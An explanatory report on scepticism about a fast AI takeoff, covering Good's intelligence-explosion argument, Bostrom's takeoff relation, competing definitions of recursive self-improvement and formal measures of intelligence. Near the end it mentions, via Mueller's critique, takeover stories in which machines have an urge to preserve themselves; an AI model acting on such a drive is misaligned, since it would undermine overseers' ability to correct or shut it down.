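# Doubts about a rapid AI takeoff and about treating intelligence as general optimisation power

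## What a fast takeoff is and what it assumes

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts about a year or less. People who expect a fast takeoff mostly argue that AI research is itself intellectual work, so once AI can do it, each generation of systems will help build a better one and progress will speed up. Sceptics doubt that progress would speed up enough to produce a fast takeoff. Some also doubt the underlying idea that intelligence is a single quantity and amounts to a general power to achieve goals.

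The endpoint of a takeoff is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters now tend to use a definition like this, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Philosophers have used a more demanding one. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) had in mind a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

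### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He had sketched it before: Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could go to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The 1965 paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" come next. In steps:

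1. People will one day build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than any human can, including one better than itself.
4. Each successor can do the same, and the gains do not dwindle from one generation to the next.
5. So machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

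Good asserted step 4 with the word "unquestionably" but never argued for it. Chalmers made the assumption explicit and called it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also listed ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. In that last case, intelligence keeps increasing with every generation, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

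The argument is also weaker on timing than its reputation suggests. Chalmers assumed only that human-level AI would arrive within centuries and that each later stage would follow within decades. To get a faster timeline, he added a separate premise that the machines doing the design work would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. Someone who accepts the rest of his version could still expect a slow takeoff.

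### Three claims that travel together

Good's argument covers only part of what people now mean when they predict a fast takeoff. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims:

- **Automated research.** Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will greatly speed up progress.
- **Superintelligence.** This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
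- **Transformation.** The world will change radically very soon afterwards, where electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

Each could be true without the one below it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a series of economic models to show that an explosion would not necessarily follow if AI systems could do AI research as well as human researchers and at the same cost. Many writers assume it would. If good ideas become harder to find as research advances, or if the work runs short of something AI cannot supply, the extra researchers may only keep progress from slowing. One such shortage could be in compute, the computing power developers use to train AI models, run them and carry out experiments.

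Superintelligence would not necessarily lead to transformation. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" capabilities on which most economic value depends. Narrow capabilities could improve quickly while broad ones lag. Politics and regulation could also hold back the use of existing systems.

### How fast is fast?

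The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the early vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject. Usage was never uniform, though, and LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, an entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, defines a "hard" takeoff as lasting anywhere from minutes to months.

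Later definitions use longer spans and often measure something else. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and as fast otherwise. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the field's terms, compares this with the economist Robin Hanson's remark that world output doubles in about 15 years. So even in Christiano's slow takeoff, output grows nearly four times as fast as usual.

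Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff from when AI could easily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. He gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, and called the number especially shaky. Because his definition starts well before human-level AI, it gives a longer takeoff than Bostrom's for the same course of events. A takeoff that lasts ten months from human-level AI is moderate in Bostrom's terms but fast in the sense used here.

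### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" is an even more confusing term. Everyone who uses it means that AI models' abilities feed back in some way into making better models, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found three different thresholds in use for what counts.

Some people use the term for any feedback, while others reserve it for full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies it to a system that could design and develop its own successor without human help, and says that AI has not reached that point. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. One person can hold two of these definitions at once. Cunningham's survey records that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic piece, also described a "prosaic" version in June 2026, in which the AI companies' productivity merely begins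 to compound.

In this report, recursive self-improvement means any feedback in which AI helps to build better AI, whether or not progress then speeds up. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without further growth in human researchers or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They roughly estimate that the feedback in 2026 was still too weak to sustain an acceleration but was getting stronger. The claim that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be true without implying an intelligence explosion.

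### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom expressed the dynamics of a takeoff as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power applied}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

The numerator is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. The denominator, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how much effort it takes to make the system one unit more intelligent at a given point. The reading-group guide describes the relation as true by definition, which seems right. We can't use it to predict anything without also saying how the numerator and denominator will change.

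At first, people do nearly all the work of improving the system. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system's own work mainly drives its improvement. The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company can be from crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time. This feedback is a kind of recursive improvement, but it is too small to notice.

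The second doubt, about what intelligence is, bears on the first. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised a more general meaning of "optimisation power", which is how strongly a process steers the world towards outcomes it ranks highly, measured by how improbable such outcomes would be by chance. If intelligence is optimisation power in this sense, every gain in intelligence is a gain in the power to improve AI, and so increases the top of Bostrom's fraction. But a system could become much better at law or chemistry and add little to the top if intelligence is instead a bundle of loosely connected skills.

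To see how much this matters, suppose a system starts at intelligence level 1 and the initial effort is enough to raise that level by one unit a year.

| Effort applied to the system | Recalcitrance | Level after 1 year | Level after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (the same human team throughout) | Constant | 2 | 6 |
| Grows with the square root of intelligence | Constant | 2.3 | 12 |
| Grows in proportion to intelligence | Constant | 2.7 | 148 |
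| Grows in proportion to intelligence | Rises in proportion to intelligence | 2 | 6 |
| Grows in proportion to intelligence | Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | Infinite | – |

In the row that ends at 148, intelligence is treated as optimisation power, so doubling the intelligence doubles the effort. In the row that ends at 12, only part of each gain carries over to AI design, so intelligence has to quadruple before the effort doubles. The two rows are hard to tell apart after one year but differ twelvefold after five.

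Full feedback does not guarantee a fast takeoff either. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the feedback, and the system improves no faster than it would with a fixed human team. Even if recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential, and in this example a thousandfold rise in intelligence takes about seven years. For that rise to take one year, intelligence would have to double roughly every five weeks.

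The bottom row is the explosive case. Bostrom makes the same assumption about recalcitrance in his own model, that each gain makes the next one easier. His version starts from slightly different conditions, and in it intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18, as Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Nothing physical reaches infinity, so the equation must fail before then. A fast takeoff depends on how far the system gets before the equation fails.

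All of these figures also take for granted that "148 times as intelligent" means something.

### Which assumption each objection denies

Some critics deny that one quantity covers both the design of AI systems and every other intellectual activity, or that a measure that works for humans also works for machines. If they are right, Good's ultraintelligent machine is not a single point on a scale that AI will one day pass, and progress in one skill need not bring progress in the others. This objection does not defeat the argument for a takeoff, because Chalmers also gives a version that needs only some self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, and a correlation between that capacity and the ones people care about. But believers in a takeoff then have to show that the correlation holds.

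Another group accepts that AI may become far more intelligent than people but denies that intelligence alone gives much power over the world. This is mainly an objection to the transformation claim, but it also applies to the research loop wherever better AI depends on slow experiments or new factories and power stations.

A third kind of doubt concerns growth. Some people accept that AI can improve AI but deny that the gains will keep up, either because recalcitrance rises or because some input runs short. Thorstad, for example, concedes for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level of it, and disputes only the growth rates. Others deny Good's starting point, at least for the near future. They think AI that can replace human researchers is still a long way off, whatever current models score in tests.

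Williams calls scepticism "responsible" when it accepts that AI capabilities are progressing rapidly but disputes the forecasts of speed and scale. He counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among those who hold this view. Such sceptics do not dismiss language models as fancy auto-complete or claim that the methods behind them are about to hit a wall, and the record gives little support for either claim. According to Anthropic, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes; two years later the figure was 12 hours. In November 2026 a mathematician at the company, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

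Thorstad's paper predates nearly all of this progress, but little of its argument depends on AI staying weak. He allows that growth may be very rapid for a while. He points out that world population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026.

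## Whether intelligence can be measured as one quantity

The phrase "148 times as intelligent" is meaningful only if intelligence can be measured on a scale with a zero and a unit, as mass can. The two formal definitions that come closest to providing such a scale are from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007 and from Yudkowsky in 2008. Both treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals of any kind, though Yudkowsky's is simpler to state.

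### Yudkowsky's measure

Almost any rearrangement of the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would not be a car. Whatever produced the Corolla therefore hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed to measure optimisation power by how tiny the target is. List every possible outcome and rank them all by the preferences of the process in question. Then compare the total with the number of outcomes at least as good as the one the process achieved:

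$$\text{optimisation power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

The base-2 logarithm gives the score in bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size. An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. The score doesn't depend on what the goal is, so a chess win and a working car can go on the same scale.

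The trouble starts with "every possible outcome". Suppose a robot has to put a ball into the right box out of 1,024, and succeeds. Its score depends on how we divide up the possibilities:

| What counts as one outcome | At least as good | All outcomes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each box | 1 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Each room, with 32 boxes to a room | 1 | 32 | 5 bits |
| Each box, except that 1,024 positions inside the right box count separately | 1,024 | 2,047 | 1 bit |

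The robot does the same thing in every row. Unlike a board game, the state of the world does not come with an obvious way to count.

One repair is to weight each outcome by how likely it would be if the optimiser did nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, does this, so a score of 2 bits means that an outcome at least as good had a one-in-four chance of happening by default. Somebody still has to supply the default probabilities. A commenter on the review notes that getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and that finding the right default is more or less "the entire problem". The review also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another, but in the version it tests, anyone can push the score as low as they like by adding an imaginary, terrible outcome that never happens, and it ends without a satisfactory measure.

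Raw optimisation power also ignores the resources used to hit the target. A computer that opens a safe by trying all million combinations scores the full 20 bits, the same as a locksmith who works out the combination in a minute. One reader of *Optimization* remarked that exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm if we ignore time and the number of attempts. Yudkowsky proposed in the post itself to divide optimisation power by the resources used, and in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Natural selection is unintelligent by this standard, even though it made the butterfly, which no engineer can yet do, because it needed billions of years.

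Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimisation power by resources made little sense, and that an economist would use a production function, which relates the output on a particular task to each of the inputs. Yudkowsky conceded much of this in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score the same per operation, yet the 80-bit mind hits a target about a trillion times smaller for only twice the work, and Yudkowsky thought it probably the better design. He called the division "handwaving" and wrote that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and many pairs cannot be ranked. We could then say that a system had improved but not by how much, and Bostrom's relation requires the amount.

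Another reader raised a harder case, in which a program has to output 10 million bits with no two neighbouring bits alike. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. If the bits instead have to form a pleasant song as an MP3 file, vastly more strings qualify and the score is lower, although writing a song takes skill and a few lines of code can solve the alternating task. Yudkowsky answered that alternating bits seem easy only because people see the short program at once, and that a searcher trying random strings would find them harder to produce than a song. This justifies using bits to describe the result, but an argument for a takeoff needs a measure of the mind that produced it.

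Hanson also asked how intelligence, defined this way, differs from wealth and power, which help people achieve unlikely goals too. The philosopher Magnus Vinding's later argument about tools concerns much the same question.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of it into mathematics. An agent takes actions. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Since the environment decides what earns a reward, it can stand for almost any task: a game of chess, a maze, or guessing the tosses of a biased coin. The intelligence of an agent π is then its average performance over all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the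 simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

E is the set of environments, and V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

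Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next number, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, and the formula gives it a higher score for that.

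The measure gives sensible results for simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue fails at the rest. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI scores highest. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, though no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning algorithms might outscore people, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from the senses.

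Unlike Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. They also accepted that an absurdly large table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. The two best-known attempts to define intelligence as goal achievement therefore differ on whether a slow, wasteful success shows any intelligence. The difference matters a lot for takeoff, because an AI that needs a whole data centre to match one researcher speeds up research much less than one that runs on a laptop.

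The formula also cannot express a very large increase. Leike and Hutter (2015) say in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it is natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. The maximum is below 1, so nothing could be twice as intelligent as a random agent on this scale. A forecast of thousandfold growth has to be about something else, such as research output.

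### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. They knew that the choice of machine could change which of two agents scored higher, but they expected it to have little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

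The choice of universal computer can matter more for an agent than for a predictor. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the computer shifts every complexity by at most a constant. If the task is to predict a computable sequence of bits, this constant limits how many extra mistakes the predictor makes before it catches up. But a difference of 20 bits in program length changes a program's weight by a factor of about a million, and an agent may never see the evidence that would correct it, because it has to act to get that evidence.

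Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of weights can distort an agent's score. In their simplest example, the agent's first move is to press one of two buttons, one of which brings full reward forever and the other none. If the weights are chosen so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total, every agent that presses the good button scores above 0.999 and every agent that presses the bad one scores below 0.001, however they do in all other environments. The definition allows this choice because every other environment keeps some weight.

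Leike and Hutter also built a "dogmatic prior", which puts a high initial probability on a world where any departure from some chosen behaviour leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI with this prior sticks to the behaviour as long as it expects a modest reward from doing so, and it never learns that departing would have been safe. When scored with an ordinary reference machine, this supposedly perfect agent can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any behaviour that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that behaviour scores almost the maximum. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

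These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. One idea is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary computer, and that an ordinary computer can imitate, with short translation programs. Some rigged machines would still pass this test. If a machine is rigged so that AIXI abandons its dogma only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, it needs about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The program for the ordinary machine to imitate the rigged one needs little more than a description of the ordinary machine and of the favoured behaviour, and "do nothing" has a very short description. The test also presupposes an ordinary machine to compare with. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports the same difficulty, and *Embedded Universal Predictive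 Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors as a reason why AIXI may never come to act optimally.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided the problem in practice by picking a machine. They sampled random programs in one very small programming language and tested agents on them. This is a reasonable way to compare learning algorithms, but the result is a score on a test that someone designed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor itself. A measure that gives almost no weight to medicine, law and running a laboratory because they are complicated may miss most of what people hope or fear AI will do.

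We can still say that a person is more intelligent than a slug, since a person would score higher under any weighting that anyone would seriously propose. The choice of machine matters when two systems have different strengths.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

A more radical objection is that no general problem-solver can exist. It is based on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. Suppose a program must predict the bit that follows 0101. If every continuation is equally likely, 0 and 1 each come next half the time, so a program that spots the pattern does no better than random guessing. The theorems extend this to learning and search in general, showing that every algorithm performs equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems of a given type. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011)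 notes that people often cite them as proof that no general-purpose algorithm can exist.

But nearly all possible problems are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives a bound showing that at most one string of bits in about 500,000 can be described in even 20 fewer bits than it contains. An even average over all problems is therefore almost entirely an average over cases with nothing to learn. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind such an average absurd for any real-world situation. The 2011 paper on Occam's razor shows that the no-free-lunch result disappears once simpler problems get more weight, and the 2023 paper argues that real problems share a good deal of structure, which suits neural networks well. Legg and Hutter answered the objection in the same way, with a formula that weights environments unevenly.

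The theorems still show that every learner needs some assumptions about the world, and that a learner is general only to the extent that its assumptions hold widely. This doesn't rule out a takeoff, because AI research takes place in the actual world and has plenty of structure to learn. But the theorems also don't support the idea that a system good at one kind of structured problem must be good at the others.

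### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly over this in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, had long disliked the term "artificial general intelligence". In a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he tells a Paris audience that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". In December he went further and dismissed the whole concept. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025) reports his argument that people are not really generalists. He gave the example of chess, which humans play terribly compared with machines, and argued that people seem general to themselves because they cannot conceive of the problems beyond them.

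Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch point that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He also thought it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone play it as well as the best grandmasters do.

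LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary, and added a counting argument. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 possible ways to sort the signals into "yes" and "no", and a brain could represent only a vanishing fraction of them. This is correct but proves little because, as before, almost all of those ways are noise that no one would ever want to compute.

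Hassabis's argument also has a gap, because it assumes "enough time, memory and data", which covers nearly everything that matters to a takeoff. An ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, and nobody expects it to start an intelligence explosion. The speed of a takeoff depends on how much time and data a system needs to learn a new skill, and being an approximate Turing machine doesn't determine how much it needs. The two men still disagreed in 2026, when Hassabis placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity and LeCun maintained that current AI is not intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

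### The case against ranking minds on one line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals but deny that it can be measured as a single quantity. They criticise what they call the linear model, in which AI climbs from narrow skills through human level to superintelligence. They point out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs an ordered quantity on its vertical axis, and in their view no such quantity exists.

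To build a single measure of intelligence, they suggest, we would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, score a system on each and combine the scores. One model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there would always be another, equally plausible model that gave a very different answer. Taking humans as the standard does not help, because no principle makes our mixture of strengths the right one. People learn languages easily but have a tiny working memory and do arithmetic slowly. We also succeed only in a narrow range of environments, and most human plans would fail at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

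They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, with occasional errors that hardly any person would make. This view challenges both enthusiasts who cite high test scores and sceptics who cite odd mistakes. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but such tests at best track wider abilities in humans, and may not do so in machines. Legg and Hutter made a similar point in 2007, arguing that a collection of special-purpose programs for common IQ questions might earn a respectable score and be next to useless otherwise. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but the mistake alone does not show that it lacks intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that humans cannot think.

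The argument against a unique scale of intelligence is convincing, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, because the claim that AI beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks doesn't depend on how those tasks are weighted. A system that is better at everything ranks higher on every scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is unlikely to be better at everything as long as its architecture differs from the brain's, but that is a prediction about future systems and does not follow from the lack of a unique scale. An AI also wouldn't have to beat people at everything to automate AI research.

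Their strongest claim is also conditional. They write that, to the extent that the correlations between different abilities are weak, reducing intelligence to one number loses a huge amount of information. We can measure whether these correlations are weak.

### Do abilities rise together?

People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern across school subjects in 1904, and a century of testing has borne it out. In a typical set of cognitive tests, a single statistical factor, known as *g*, accounts for around 40 to 50% of the differences in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is one thing in the brain or the joint effect of many, but it predicts performance at school and work either way.

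AI models show a similar pattern: those that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this to build its Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average would not work, because developers run their models on different benchmarks and old benchmarks become too easy. Epoch instead borrows a method from educational testing. It assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

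$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 20 points above that level should score about 88%, and a model 20 points below it about 12%. Because many models share some benchmarks, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

Benchmark scores can rise together without reflecting a single quantity. Newer models usually have more compute and better data, which improve almost every skill at once, so scores would rise together even if the skills were largely unrelated inside the model. The index is also limited to benchmarks, which mostly test work that a computer can mark. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second pattern in the scores besides general capability. Anthropic's Claude models were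 relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Controlled tests on realistic work also show uneven skills.

Still, an index can be useful without corresponding to a single thing in nature. A consumer price index depends on someone's choice of goods and weights, but it can still show that inflation is high. The capabilities index is informative in the same way, and METR used an index of this kind to judge how fast Anthropic's models were improving. If scores on the benchmarks in the capabilities index continue to move together, that is some evidence that the ability to build AI is correlated with the other abilities people care about, as Chalmers's weaker argument requires.

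Scores on the index cannot be compared as ratios. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The zero point is a convention, as it is in Celsius, so a 15% higher score does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. A steady rise in points could accompany accelerating, steady or slowing growth in what the models contribute to research, so a forecaster has to measure that contribution directly.

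### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is another single number that could serve as a yardstick. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has left at each step, so lower is better and a perfect predictor would score 1. Prediction was suggested as a test of intelligence long before today's models. Legg and Hutter describe a proposal by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney to replace the Turing test with text compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction. When they wrote, the best programs could compress English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people, who can draw on grammar, logic and knowledge of the world, managed about 1. These figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.8 and 2 per character.

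Perplexity has advantages over an index. It takes little compute to calculate, has a natural unit and doesn't require anyone to weight the tasks, although someone must still choose the text. It also allows a direct comparison with people. But Legg and Hutter noted the main worry in 2007, that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whether its attempts at a task succeed, can make the model far better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

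## Whether greater intelligence gives greater power over the world

Hanson's question of how intelligence differs from wealth and power also matters for what a more intelligent system could do. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a short forum note, points out that intelligence and resources are hard to separate in practice, since intelligent people can earn money and money can buy other people's intelligence. Many sceptics think that takeoff forecasts owe much of their persuasiveness to this unclear distinction.

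### The charge of equivocation

An argument equivocates if it uses a word in two senses and works only because nobody notices the change. Sceptics have an argument like this in mind:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. AI systems are becoming much more intelligent, as tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning show.
3. So AI systems are becoming much better at achieving goals of every kind, including getting rich, winning wars and taking control of countries.

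In lines 1 and 3, "intelligence" means success at goals in general. The evidence in line 2 concerns only skill at reasoning tasks.

Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, makes the charge most clearly. He was answering the writer Lukas Gloor, who adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and infers that the agents with the greatest all-round ability to achieve goals are the most likely to shape the future. This is close to true by definition. But Vinding points out that AI researchers work on cognitive abilities, which are only one part of all-round ability. Getting more energy out of solar panels is another part, and they don't work on that. He calls moving between these two senses of "intelligence" a motte and bailey, in which someone retreats from a bold claim to a safe one when challenged and returns to the bold one afterwards.

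*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) also separates intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems with aids such as technological artefacts. People today have much more techne than Stone Age people but much the same brains. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, criticises the book for never defining intelligence, which lets it draw on different facets of intelligence and combine them in worst-case scenarios. The review contrasts this with precision engineering, where engineers long ago built machine tools that made better tools than any human hand could, in a kind of singularity of precision. Because precision is defined as the tolerance to which a part is made, anyone can say how far this process went and which physical limits it reached.

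Sceptics are right that many short versions of the argument for a rapid takeoff do not explain why greater intelligence would give greater power, but this gap does not refute the argument. Believers in a takeoff can fill it by claiming that a system that reasons much better than people would find ways to get whatever tools, money and allies it lacked. In most of their other arguments, sceptics try to show that this claim is false or that the system would gain these things only slowly.

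### Tools, institutions and trust

Vinding points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would drive no faster and our power stations would supply no more energy than the day before. We might improve them more quickly, but he puts the efficiency of most such machines at 15 to 40% of the physical maximum, which leaves room for one to three doublings. We could also build more machines, but the existing machines and energy supply would limit how fast.

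Vinding's *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017) disputes the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. He argues that a clever person without arms or legs would not escape from one. People also needed hands, vocal cords, an upright walk and a brain that could absorb culture, and over a long time they used all of these to develop tools that keep them away from lions altogether. Vinding thinks cognitive abilities are also tools, so that it is "tools all the way down". He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on countless separate activities, and people don't worry that GDP will suddenly explode once it reaches a certain level.

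*When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*, turns this into an argument about takeoff. It borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, which then go into the computers they use for the next design. Although this loop already includes calculations that no human could do, Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding expects that if a million times as many agents worked on improving software, hardware and energy would soon limit their progress. On this view, whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on whether the economy can grow explosively.

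The IQ example is a weaker objection to a fast takeoff than it looks, because it mostly describes the world immediately after a sudden gain in intelligence. Everyone agrees that such a gain would not by itself change the existing stock of machines. People disagree about how much a far more capable workforce could change in a year, and the example can't settle that.

After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel attributes Trump's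 power to the authority of a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

Patel also distinguishes between what intelligence does for individuals and what it does for groups. A person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

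Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, attacks the same step in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article that describes AGI as an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), the Internet Governance Project's summary of an earlier version, lists three fallacies that Mueller finds in predictions of AI catastrophe. The first is the belief that a machine can have general intelligence comparable to ours. The second is anthropomorphism, here meaning crediting machines with human-like goals and an urge to preserve themselves, and the third is a mistaken view of the power of "superior calculating intelligence". Mueller considers the fallacies interrelated, and in stories of AI takeover they often are, but a forecast of takeoff in the sense used here assumes much less. A system with no drives of its own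 could still speed up research if its owners told it to.

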